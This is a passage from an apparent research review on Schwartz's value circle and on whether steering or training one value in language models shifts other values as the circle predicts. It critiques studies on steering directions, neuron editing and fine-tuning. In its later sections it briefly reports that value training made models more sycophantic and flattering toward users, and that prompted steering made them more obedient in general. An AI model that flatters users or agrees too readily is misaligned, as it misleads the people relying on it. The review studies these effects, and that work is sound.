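Errors that similar questions share are more worrying, because they could create an apparent trade-off. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil off for breaking a rule just before the second survey. Still annoyed, she gives low ratings to rules, customs and good behaviour, and a high one to independence. Her change scores would fit the value circle well, even if she returned to her usual views by the evening. If passing moods and answering habits affect answers according to how similar the questions are, the errors themselves could produce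 the circular pattern.

The similarities in meaning between values roughly form a circle. In Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, 109 psychology students rated how similar 16 values were, comparing all 120 pairs on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers did not ask how important the values were to them. Across seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil, such judgments of meaning produced maps broadly like Schwartz's. Understanding the words is apparently enough to produce something like the circle, without any conflict between the person's own goals.

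Similarity of meaning probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Coelho and colleagues cite one of the Cardiff memory experiments, in which it correlated only −0.26 with the gap in importance between two values, accounting for about 7% of the variation. People may also judge freedom and obedience to be dissimilar partly because they have seen them conflict, so finding that values form a circle by meaning doesn't rule out that they also form one by motive.

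Researchers could reduce shared errors by surveying people several times within a week and averaging the answers, which would even out passing moods. They could also ask each person's friends to rate them. The Cardiff ranking experiment used different values in its second list, so errors tied to a particular item can't explain its results, though errors tied to meaning still could.

### The circle in raw ratings

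In *Does the value circle exist within persons or only across persons*, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found the circle within individuals. They used unfolding, which places people and values on the same map, and which Daniel and colleagues later used with children. When the values form a circle on that map, anyone close to conformity has to be far from stimulation. The map represented most individuals well in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran.

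Those analyses used centred scores, so Borg and Bardi repeated them with the raw ratings. A flat map of 69 British students' ratings no longer showed a circle. When they added a third dimension, the circle reappeared, and a single plane contained 97% of the spread of the values. The extra dimension mostly reflected how highly each student rated values in general. The other four samples gave similar results. This is good evidence that centring doesn't create the circle, although it concerns people's values at one moment, not how they change.

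According to Daniel and colleagues, the theoretical circle describes some children better than others, and one longitudinal study found that children's values fit it better as they grew older. Centring uses the same arithmetic at every age, so it can't explain that improvement, but younger children may also answer more carelessly, which could make their values appear to fit less well.

When Borg and Bardi forced the values in six samples onto a perfect circle, centred scores fitted better than raw ratings in every sample. In the largest, 54,673 people from the European Social Survey, stress (a measure of misfit) fell from 0.101 with raw ratings to 0.045 with centred ones. But when the values could go anywhere on the map, centring made the fit slightly worse in all six samples. Centred data therefore make the evenly spaced circle that the cosine rule assumes look more accurate than it is.

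Centring also makes values appear to conflict more strongly. In the raw ratings, between 76% and 100% of the correlations between values were positive, depending on the sample. Among 327 British psychology students, all 45 correlations were positive, so students who rated conformity highly also tended to rate self-direction highly. Borg and Bardi cite a similar contrast from a meta-analysis of values and personality, where the correlation between power and agreeableness was −0.25 with raw ratings and −0.57 with centred ones.

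Whether the raw or the centred figure is closer to the truth depends on why some people rate everything highly. If they only have a habit of giving high answers, centring removes a distortion. But Borg and Bardi suggest that some people may be more guided by values in general. In the European data, people with higher average ratings were more likely to say they had a sense of direction in life (r = 0.22). That correlation could reflect a real difference, but the answering habit might also produce it. If the difference is real, all of a person's values could become more important at once, and centring would erase that change. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre.

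Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, compared centred and uncentred scores using simulated data, where the true scores are known ("ipsatization" here means centring and similar corrections). Centring gave more accurate scores when the data contained a factor common to all the answers, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev's 2020 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, reports that uncentred scores were biased when the common factor was large compared with the differences between values, or when the values were negatively correlated.

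Rudnev concludes that it is impossible to give general advice on which method to use. In research on people, the right method depends on how their values are actually related, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. Reporting the results from both methods would at least show which conclusions depend on the choice.

### Samples where opposing values don't conflict

The value circle varies more across samples than it should if centring alone produced it. Schwartz found a perfect match to the theoretical order in only one of 40 early samples. In the meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues, the values in two of the eight clusters formed two opposed groups instead of a circle.

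One of these clusters covered 74,136 people, and 79% of its tables came from Eastern Europe. Region can't fully explain the cluster, because other Eastern European samples fell into one that fit the theory better. The second cluster included tables from many regions, including seven of the eight from sub-Saharan Africa. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that people in these clusters may see their values in terms of modernity and tradition.

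They also estimated the correlation between values at exactly opposite points of the circle, after allowing for measurement error. It was −0.20, −0.11 and 0.04 in the three clusters that fitted the theory well, and 0.11 and 0.32 in the two that clearly did not. Across all clusters, it ranged from −1.00 in one with many Nordic students to 0.62 in one that was mainly English-speaking and Latin American.

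Steinmetz and colleagues attribute the high positive figure to respondents' answering habits, which may also have weakened the negative correlations elsewhere. They did not record whether each study centred its data, so centring could also explain some of the differences. In the cluster at −1.00, 27 of the 45 correlations were negative, which resembles centred data more than the raw ratings that Borg and Bardi examined.

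Even where the circle fits well, people who care more than others about one value seem to care only slightly less than others about its opposite, or no less. Changes within a person need not follow the same pattern. If they do, forecasting raw scores would require adding a positive constant to the cosine rule. Compatible values would then rise, unrelated values would rise a little, and conflicting values would stay about the same.

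## Value structure inside language models and the effects of steering one value

Steering one value may affect others because of how the model already represents them. If a model's values form a circle before steering, that structure could help developers predict side effects. Researchers have looked for this circle in models' answers and in their internal activity.

### Answers to questionnaires

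Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a 57-item questionnaire that covers 19 values. Each model answered it 300 times under each of several prompts. They correlated the values across the 300 runs, as psychologists do across people, and compared the resulting map of values with one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

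With the questionnaire's ordinary instructions, the models' maps matched the human one poorly, with misfit ranging from 0.42 to 0.92 (0 is a perfect match). Models tended either to give nearly the same answers every time or to answer questions about the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that treating the models as individuals with coherent priorities is a mistake.

The misfit fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the researchers told the model to answer as a person with one priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". On average, the models then gave high scores to values near the chosen one and low scores to values on the far side of the circle. In five of the six models, the scores closely followed a sine curve. The researchers repeated this with each value as the chosen one, so the curve doesn't arise just because some values are generally popular.

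This resembles the human pattern, but a model could produce it by playing a character, much as the Cardiff students may have answered as the kind of person their classmates admired. The curve also doesn't include the same model's ordinary answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the conflicting values fell when the researchers chose a priority or were already low.

Models' default answers are less varied than people's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) questioned 106 models in 625 contexts and found that the advanced ones share a "crystallized value core" that doesn't reflect human diversity. This makes it hard to look for the circle by comparing models, because values that hardly vary between models can't show a clear pattern of correlations. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) adds that models' questionnaire answers often differ from the values they express in open-ended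 conversation.

### Choices between conflicting values

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured that kind of difference in ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model answered a values questionnaire and then 1,440 questions about concrete dilemmas. One dilemma sets power against universalism by describing a country's plan for a large water project that would secure its regional dominance but damage the ecosystems of countries downstream. GPT-4o rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly each answer expressed a value.

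Conformity was 0.99 points lower in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, relative to each model's other values. Tradition was 0.78 higher, although Schwartz puts it in the same wedge as conformity. Benevolence was 0.64 higher, while its neighbour universalism was 0.53 lower. Self-direction was 0.65 higher, even though it conflicts with tradition. A model's priorities can evidently change between settings without following the pattern Schwartz's circle predicts. Part of the shift may reflect the different questions, so to learn what training changed, developers should use the same test before and after it.

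The models' value shifts fitted the circle somewhat better when choices were urgent and forced. Security rose by 0.58 and conformity by 0.33 relative to ordinary dilemmas, while hedonism fell by 0.47 and stimulation by 0.32. These four values moved in the same directions among young Europeans after the financial crisis. Tradition also rose among the Europeans, but it fell by 0.54 in the models.

Zhang and colleagues also told two of the models to treat a single value as their supreme principle. The chosen value came first in all 20 tests, including those for power and hedonism, which both models had ranked ninth or tenth. The researchers report only the chosen value's rank, not what happened to its neighbours and opposites.

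### A circle in the wording

Something like the circle also appears when no model answers the questionnaire. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted the wording of 57 questionnaire items into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They measured how similar the embeddings were for each pair of the 19 values and compared these similarities with the correlations between the same values in human answers. Across the 171 pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.74, so the wording alone accounted for 55% of the variation in the human correlations.

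The embeddings gave hardly any negative similarities between values until Pellert and colleagues centred them by subtracting the average embedding of all the items from each one. As with people's answers, centring could create the negative signs but not the order of the values. The results may also have been influenced by the questionnaire's availability online, since it may have been in the models' training text.

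The result extends Coelho and colleagues' finding that people's judgments of meaning produce a map of values broadly like Schwartz's. An embedding records that the words for conformity and independence are used differently, but it doesn't favour one value over the other. Finding a circle of values inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model has competing priorities, or that changing one would change the others.

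### Graphs of which values change together

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast of this kind. They gave two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, questions about 17 values under many conditions. In some, the model played a character with a given name, job and personality type. In others, the researchers amplified a single feature of the model's internal activity 100-fold. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many simpler components.

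An algorithm used 2,525 sets of scores to infer a causal graph, in which arrows run from each value to those it seems to influence. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. They then used new characters and questions to test which graph better predicted the values that would change along with a given value. The table shows how often values changed when each graph predicted a change and when it didn't.

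| Model and method | Model's own graph: change predicted | Model's own graph: no change predicted | GPT-4o's graph: change predicted | GPT-4o's graph: no change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, characters | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, characters | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The values that GPT-4o's graph predicted would change did so less often than the rest. The models' own graphs did better, though the advantage was modest except in the last row. Similarly, Daniel and colleagues found that children's later changes were easier to predict with a map of their own group's values than with the theoretical circle.

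Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs from the human one. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4o generated the "human" graph without any human data. Several of the 17 "values", such as anxiety disorder and social cynicism, are also not on Schwartz's circle. The test counted a change in either direction as a success, so it can't show whether conflicting values fall.

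Spillover depended heavily on the method. Giving the model a character changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while amplifying a feature changed about four in either model.

### How a steering direction is made

A model's activity at one stage of its processing is a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B, and a steering direction is a list of the same length. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* took 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the model's answers into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't. The direction for that value was the difference between the average activity for the two sets.

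This procedure does not ensure that the directions for conformity and security are independent. If answers that express conformity also tend to express caution, the difference between the averages will contain some of both.

If both directions are scaled to length one, their overlap can be measured by their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the directions for conformity and security have an inner product of 0.7, which means an angle of about 46°. Adding one unit of the conformity direction moves the model's activity one unit along conformity and 0.7 units along security. Changing the strength scales both shifts by the same factor, so doubling it gives shifts of 2 and 1.4 units.

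This explains how steering can cause spillover without any of the human processes, such as facing a dilemma or becoming dissatisfied with oneself. If the directions for ten values lay at the angles of the value circle, the cosine rule would describe the internal movement exactly, with k equal to 1. The effect on what the model writes could still differ, because later processing may amplify one movement and make no use of another.

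### Do steering directions form the circle?

Abootorabi and colleagues extracted directions for 20 values and tested whether the angles between them matched the circle. For each value, they used 200 questions, each with a neutral answer and one that expressed the value. They compared seven methods for extracting the directions. Some derive the direction from how the model's activity differs between the two answers. Others adjust it by trial and error until the model is more likely to give the answer that expresses the value than the neutral one.

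The table shows how closely the similarities between directions followed the circle in the model Qwen3.5-9B. A correlation of 1 would mean that the similarities had exactly the predicted order. The base model was trained only to continue text, while the instruction-tuned model was trained further to act as an assistant.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
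|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Differences in activity | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Differences in activity | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Differences in activity | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Differences in activity | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | Optimised on behaviour | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Optimised on behaviour | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Optimised on behaviour | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| No steering (activity for each value) | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |

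The directions based on differences reflect how the model represents the value. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that optimisation can instead produce any direction that makes the model choose the right answer, including shortcuts unrelated to the value's meaning. Two directions can therefore strengthen conformity about equally but have different side effects. Gains in the target value were fairly similar across methods in this model, at 5.5 to 11.7 percentage points, so the researchers had to distinguish the methods by their effects on other values.

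Even for the best match, the circle accounts for only about 26% of the variation in similarity between the base model's directions, on a linear measure. The match tends to improve with model size, rising from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested with CAA. But with every method, the match was weaker after instruction tuning, which matters because companies deploy instruction-tuned models as assistants.

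The data could have made some of the directions similar. Most of the questions came from a collection of arguments where one argument can have labels for several values. If many arguments are labeled as both conformity and security, the two directions will be similar partly because they come from similar texts. When the researchers gave priority to arguments with a single label, the best method's match fell from 0.51 to 0.31 in Qwen. About half the arguments in that check still had several labels, so the size of this effect is still unclear. New questions and paraphrased wording made much less difference.

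### Effects on the other values

Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured the effect on the other 19. They measured how often the model chose the answer that expressed a value over the neutral one. This gave a 20 × 20 table, with 380 entries for spillover from one value to another.

They report that steering raises compatible values and suppresses conflicting ones if the steering directions come from differences in activity. One of their measures was how consistently the average effect declined with distance from the target value, where 1 is a perfect decline and 0 is no trend. In Qwen, the four difference methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the three optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama, the difference methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the optimised methods scored below zero. Most of these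 averages covered 40 pairs of values, so many individual pairs may not follow the trend even when the average does.

But the researchers centred the table before calculating these results. They subtracted each row's average to remove the general strength of a steering direction, and each column's average to allow for values that are easy to raise. They had also centred the directions before comparing their angles. A simplified case shows what this hides. Suppose steering towards conformity affects three other values as follows.

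| Other value | Change in how often the model chooses it | After subtracting the row's average |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +8 points | +3 |
| Power | +5 points | 0 |
| Stimulation | +2 points | −3 |

Stimulation falls in the centred figures, as the circle predicts, although the model chose it more often than before. The study reports uncentred gains only for the target value, in the appendices, and gives no uncentred effects on the other values. It is therefore good evidence that compatible values gain more than conflicting ones, but it doesn't establish that conflicting values fall. Both models in this test were base models, so an assistant might behave differently.

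The link between an orderly set of directions and orderly side effects is also uncertain, because a larger push produces clearer effects on everything. In Llama, three of the four difference methods raised the target value by 18 to 20 points, while the optimised methods raised it by only 6 to 7.5. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with one measure of orderly side effects, but the gain in the target value correlated with that measure almost as strongly, at 0.78.

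### When a push on one value pushes them all

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compares uncentred directions for four values in answers to questions about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. In Llama 3.1-8B, the directions suitable for steering had inner products of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. By this measure, steering towards any one of the values also pushes the model most of the way along the other three directions.

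This could be true of a model whose directions also form a perfect circle after centring. Suppose that four directions, placed a quarter-turn apart on the circle, share a large common part, so that

inner product = 0.85 + 0.15 × cos(angle on the circle)

Subtracting the average direction removes the common part. Scaling the remaining parts back to unit length, as Abootorabi and colleagues do, then leaves only the cosine.

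| Relation to conformity | Overlap before centring | Overlap after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated value | 0.85 | 0 |
| Conflicting value | 0.70 | −1 |

In this invented example, steering the model towards conformity would also move it towards self-direction, though slightly less than towards unrelated values. The centred figures would still show conformity and self-direction as perfect opposites. Raw human ratings also seemed to need a positive constant added to the cosine rule, but here the constant is much larger than the cosine term.

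Pan and colleagues correct for the overlap by subtracting some of the other directions. In the earlier example, where conformity and security have an inner product of 0.7, the corrected push consists of 1.96 units of conformity minus 1.37 units of security:

- movement along conformity: 1.96 − (0.7 × 1.37) = 1.00
- movement along security: (0.7 × 1.96) − 1.37 = 0.00

The general method multiplies the desired changes by the inverse of the Gram matrix, which is a table of all the inner products. It requires no further training, but it makes the push longer, about 1.4 units instead of 1 in this example, because the two parts partly cancel. If developers keep the push at its original length, the movement along conformity will be only 0.71 of what it was.

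To test the correction, the researchers steered a smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, on 200 climate questions. Another model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which emphasized a given value more. A result of 50% means that steering made no difference on average. The net effect is the result for the target value minus the average result for the other three values.

| Steering | More emphasis on target value | More emphasis on other values | Net effect |
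|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, but most of the improvement came from less emphasis on the other values, and the target value rose by only 1.6 percentage points. In one example, a person asked how to persuade a landlord to install better insulation. With uncorrected steering towards accuracy, the answer covered savings and property value. With the correction, it recommended checking the attic and measuring the insulation, and the emphasis on economics dropped from 3 to 0 on a five-point scale.

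For developers who want to leave other values alone, the correction isn't clearly an improvement. Uncorrected steering left the average emphasis on other values almost exactly at 50%, despite the large overlap between the directions, while corrected steering pushed it well below 50%. If falls count as spillover as well as rises, there was more spillover on average after the correction. This counts as success under a score that subtracts the other values' result from the target's, because a fall in other values raises that score as much as an equal rise in the target.

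The geometry also does not predict this fall, because the correction should leave the activity unchanged along the other three directions. The fall may result from the limit of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) on each answer. An answer that gives more space to accuracy has less left for economics, just as raising one value in a ranking pushes others down. The model might still give economics as much weight as before when a question calls for it.

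The gains were smaller in other models. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correction raised the net effect of the same kind of direction from 1.0% to 3.4%, and in Qwen2.5-7B the gain was 4.7 percentage points. The four climate values aren't Schwartz's. Social justice and duties to future generations could both belong to universalism, and none of the four is clearly the opposite of another. The study therefore tests whether researchers can separate overlapping directions, but not whether the side effects follow the value circle.

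### What overlapping directions have in common

The common part may come from the instructions used to find the directions rather than from the values. Pan and colleagues obtained their main directions by comparing the model's activity with and without instructions to adopt a persona that emphasised a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* suggests that such instructions have effects of their own. It extracted two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values, an intrinsic one from answers the model gave without being told to express the value and a prompted one from answers it gave when told to do so.

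The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value partly overlapped, and either could strengthen the value. In Qwen2.5-7B, intrinsic directions raised scores on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and prompted directions raised them by 2.21. After the researchers removed the overlap, the rest of the intrinsic directions raised scores by only 0.47, while the rest of the prompted directions still raised them by 1.62.

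Prompting added a similar component to each value's direction. When the researchers subtracted each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along their average made models follow instructions more closely, even in a translation task unrelated to values. Developers who steer with a conformity direction extracted from prompted answers could therefore make their assistant more obedient in general. They might mistake this obedience for a stronger value, particularly when the value is conformity, and they could not predict the effect from the value circle.

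The part that intrinsic and prompted directions share looks more like Schwartz's circle. On a two-dimensional map that captured 72.5% of the variation, the shared parts for the ten values formed groups similar to his four. The groups matched the theory fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7), and the individual values matched it better than chance. The differences between intrinsic and prompted directions didn't form a circle. This kind of mapping normally removes the average first, so this result, too, is better evidence about the order of the values than about whether steering one lowers its opposites.

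The same researchers found some evidence that a conflicting value actually falls. They steered Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games. Both behaviours increased when the model was steered towards power and decreased when it was steered towards benevolence. This fits the opposition between the two values, and it is based on the model's choices rather than its descriptions of itself. But the experiment covers only one pair of values in one model, and steering towards benevolence could reduce ruthless play without changing how much the model values status in other settings.

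### Editing individual neurons

A direction combines the activity of many neurons, the small units that make up much of a model. Researchers can try to reduce spillover by changing only the neurons most closely tied to the target value. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) compares this approach, called NeVA, with ConVA, which steers along whole directions. The paper measures how much an intervention on each of the ten values also changes the other nine.

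Steering one value with NeVA affected other values less than steering with ConVA did. ConVA often activated values in several of Schwartz's four groups other than the target's, while more of NeVA's side effects stayed within the target's group. A NeVA edit aimed at conformity would therefore be more likely to affect tradition and security, which are in the same group, than benevolence or achievement.

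This matches the half of the human pattern in which compatible values rise together. In the other half, compensatory change, conflicting values fall, so low leakage into the opposite group would be evidence against it. A precise edit might make an assistant more conformist and somewhat more traditional while barely changing its inventiveness, which would be convenient for developers but isn't what the cosine rule predicts.

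## Changing one value by instructions or training

Developers more often shape an assistant through instructions and further training than by steering its internal activity. Chen and Shen tested whether these methods also change values they don't target. Their experiments use Schwartz's ten values and compare each model before and after the change. This setup is close to the case of a company that wants a more conformist assistant.

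### Measuring what else changes

A language model wrote two everyday scenes for every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. For each of the 264 scenes and each of 56 narrow values, such as obedience or daring, it wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, which gives the dataset's 29,568 items. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making breakfast. Pouring plenty of syrup over the pancakes expresses hedonism, while ignoring a craving for coffee and feeding the children suppresses it.

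Chen and Shen converted each model's ratings of these actions into scores from −1 (against the value) to +1 (for it), and averaged the 56 narrow values into Schwartz's ten. They then defined three measures of change:

- The target gain is the change in the average score of the target value, v: gain(v) = score after − score before.
- The normalised shift is the average change in another value, w, per unit of gain in the target: shift(w) = average change in w / |gain(v)|.
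- The coupling matrix, R, records which values change together. For each pair of values, R(u, w) is the rank correlation, across scenes, between the change in u and the change in w. It is close to 1 if w rises most in the scenes where u rises most, and close to −1 if w rises least in those scenes.

Developers would want the normalised shift for forecasting spillover, and it could also supply the constant k in the cosine rule. But the paper's results tables report gains and coupling, not normalised shifts.

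The main experiments tested instructions for raising security and for lowering power, hedonism and stimulation in four models. The instructions named and defined the target value, then gave two, four or eight examples of decisions that consistently favoured it or went against it. The table shows the gains with eight examples.

| Model | Raise security | Lower power | Lower hedonism | Lower stimulation |
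|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Chen and Shen evidently count a change in the intended direction as a positive gain, although their printed formula would give a negative gain for a successful attempt to lower a value. They treat negative gains as failures and label one chart "directional target gain". On that reading, GPT-4o-mini favoured stimulation more after instructions to favour it less, whether it was given two, four or eight examples (−0.11, −0.18 and −0.14). Under either sign convention, GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction to the other three models.

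GPT-4o-mini was also erratic when the instructions promoted universalism. The gain was −0.09 with two examples, 0.18 with four and 0.02 with eight. Any forecast of side effects depends on the target value moving as intended, which isn't a safe assumption for this model.

### Is the coupling more than chance?

Chen and Shen summarise each coupling matrix in one number, which they call the system-level tax. It lies between 0.09 and 0.15 across all 48 combinations of model, target and number of examples in the main experiments. They interpret it as the degree to which values are entangled, so that changing one requires coordinated changes in others.

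It is not obvious how large a correlation this number represents. The printed formula squares every entry in the matrix, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by √10. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten entries on the diagonal would by themselves bring the result to 1. The reported scores must therefore leave the diagonal out. If the rest of the formula is right, a score of 0.11 spreads over 90 remaining entries:

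typical correlation = 0.11 × √(10/90) ≈ 0.04

Another chart in the paper suggests that Chen and Shen divided by √90 instead of the √10 in the printed formula. It shows a separate coupling score for each of the ten values, on an axis from 0.25 to 0.55, for a GPT model with eight examples. Under the printed formula, the overall score is a kind of average of these ten scores, so it should also fall in that range, but the reported overall scores for GPT are 0.12 to 0.14. Dividing by √90 fits the numbers much better, and it would mean that a score of 0.11 reflects a typical correlation of 0.11. This is an inference from the published figures, but it seems more likely than the correlation of 0.04 that the printed formula implies.

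Even 0.11 could be due to chance. The test set contains 9,002 items from about 80 scenes, but R is defined using one change score per value per scene. If two values changed independently across 80 scenes, their correlation would typically be about 1/√79, or 0.11, positive or negative. Counting the supporting and suppressing actions in each scene separately would double the sample and lower the chance level to about 0.08.

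The scores also hardly depend on how well the instructions worked. Gemini gained between 0.65 and 0.83 on hedonism and had a coupling score of 0.12 or 0.13, while GPT-4o-mini gained only 0.02 to 0.06 and had a score of 0.13 or 0.14. An instruction with almost no average effect could still have shifted answers in individual scenes in both directions, but random variation is a simpler explanation.

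Such variation can be large. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, asked the same questions five times in a subjective task (predicting which emoji goes with a message), answered over half of them inconsistently, even at a setting meant to keep randomness low. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a control in which the model answers twice under the same instructions. The coupling in that control would show how much of the reported tax is noise.

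Chen and Shen checked whether their results depend on a few scenes by recalculating the scores on random subsets containing 80% of the scenes. The overall score varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02. But scores produced by noise would also be stable, because the overall size of 45 chance correlations changes little from one subset to another.

### Do the trade-offs mirror human values?

The paper's boldest claim is that the coupling between values recovers Schwartz's circle, even though the calculation uses no information about the circle. Its evidence is that the most strongly coupled values tend to be adjacent on the circle and often include conformity, tradition and security.

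Three values picked at random from a circle of ten would be neighbours one time in 12, so the result is somewhat unusual but not conclusive. It also doesn't test the circle's main prediction, because a value's coupling score squares its correlations, which removes their signs. Conformity would get the same score whether it rose with tradition and fell with self-direction, as the circle predicts, or did the reverse. A proper test would compare each signed correlation with the cosine of the angle between the two values, and the paper doesn't report this comparison.

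Chen and Shen also report that strong links often connect distant parts of the circle, and that some are positive and others negative. Strong links between opposite values would support the human pattern if they were negative and contradict it if they were positive. Chen and Shen interpret the distant links as a sign that the interventions change relations between distant values, rather than only strengthening neighbouring ones. This interpretation fits poorly with the claim that the trade-offs closely mirror human values.

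The coupling matrix describes which values change together across scenes, but spillover is how much each value changes on average. Even a perfect circle in the matrix therefore wouldn't show that conflicting values fall. Suppose training raises conformity by 0.4 in work scenes and 0.2 in family scenes, and raises self-direction by 0.1 in work scenes and 0.3 in family scenes. The changes have a correlation of −1, even though both values rose in every scene. An instruction could also lower self-direction by the same amount in every scene and produce no correlation.

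One of the paper's examples shows a side effect opposite to the one the circle predicts. A model playing someone at a free health fair initially offered to guide families and watch their children. After it was instructed to suppress power, it chose to "wait quietly and let families manage on their own". Power and benevolence conflict on the circle, so suppressing power should have made the model more helpful. The model may have treated taking charge and helping out as the same behaviour. Chen and Shen selected examples with large changes, so this one doesn't show how often helpfulness fell.

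The researchers also argue that strongly coupled values carry more risk because changes in them are amplified. But the chart comparing "amplification" in strongly and weakly coupled values plots the coupling score itself. The strongly coupled group scores higher because the researchers used that score to select it.

### Two ways of training, with different results

Chen and Shen also compared supervised fine-tuning (on sample answers) with preference optimisation (on pairs of answers) in Qwen. They write that supervised fine-tuning produces higher gains with little extra coupling, and that preference optimisation produces similar or higher gains with more coupling. The table gives averages over several points in training, except for supervised fine-tuning on hedonism, which was measured at only one point.

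| Target | Gain, supervised | Gain, preference | Coupling, supervised | Coupling, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower hedonism | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Lower power | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Raise security | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Lower stimulation | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |

Supervised fine-tuning gained more than preference optimisation only on stimulation. On power, the main text's example, it moved the value in the wrong direction at four of the six points measured, and its best result was 0.029, compared with 0.125 for preference optimisation. The main text is right that preference optimisation came with more coupling on power and security, but there was practically no difference on the other two values.

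Both kinds of training were meant to raise security but lowered it. Instructions raised it by 0.12 to 0.16 in the same model. A developer who assumed that the training had worked and applied the cosine rule would have got the direction of every predicted side effect wrong.

Small gains also make the normalised shift unreliable. If power changes by 0.011 and universalism happens to change by 0.022, the ratio is 2, which looks like a huge spillover but could come from a few answers. Developers should probably calculate the ratio only if the target value has clearly changed.

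### Side effects of training on ordinary conversations

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used 15 everyday descriptions of an assistant's behaviour, including empathy, honesty, curiosity, privacy and deception, instead of Schwartz's values. They argue that Schwartz's questionnaire assumes agency and coherent preferences, and that many of its values are hard to express in a chat.

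The researchers took four public collections of paired answers and used a language model to label the values in each answer. For each trait, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and trained models to prefer that answer. They did this with eight versions of three model families, and also tried instructions alone and instructions combined with training. The trained models then answered 6,360 prompts about 212 political topics, and the researchers counted the values in the answers.

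Strengthening one value led the models to express related values more, and sometimes contrasting ones too. The increase in related values resembles the rise in compatible values among people, but a developer relying on compensatory change would not expect contrasting values to increase as well. However, the 15 traits have no agreed positions on a circle, so "contrasting" is a looser description here than "conflicting" is in Schwartz's theory.

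Some of the spillover may have a simple cause in the training data. When two stronger models labelled the selected answers, a typical answer was labelled with about five of the traits. An answer that expresses empathy may also include a follow-up question and personal advice, so training on it rewards all three. Before training, developers could count how often values appear together in their examples, and those counts might well predict side effects better than the value circle does.

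The labels were also imperfect. Human annotators found the intended trait in 99% of the answers chosen for violence but only 38% of those chosen for empathy, perhaps because they expect assistants to be empathetic and notice empathy only when it is unusually strong.

Another possible cause is how Arora and colleagues built the pairs. If the original raters had rejected the answer that expressed the trait, the researchers reversed the preference. They did this in 55% of the honesty pairs, so training for honesty also rewarded many answers that raters had considered worse for some reason. All 15 datasets contain such reversals, which could contribute to side effects unrelated to any particular value.

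Whichever value the researchers strengthened, the models used more human-like language and became more validating and sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The value circle can't predict side effects that are the same for every target value. Prompted steering directions also share a component that makes models more obedient.

### Values and harmful answers

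Strengthening a value can also change how safe a model's answers are. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to give models Schwartz values such as benevolence or achievement, then examined the safety of the models' answers. Chen and Shen cite this work as evidence that training on values can amplify harmful behaviour. But Arora and colleagues found that strengthening positive values made models safer.

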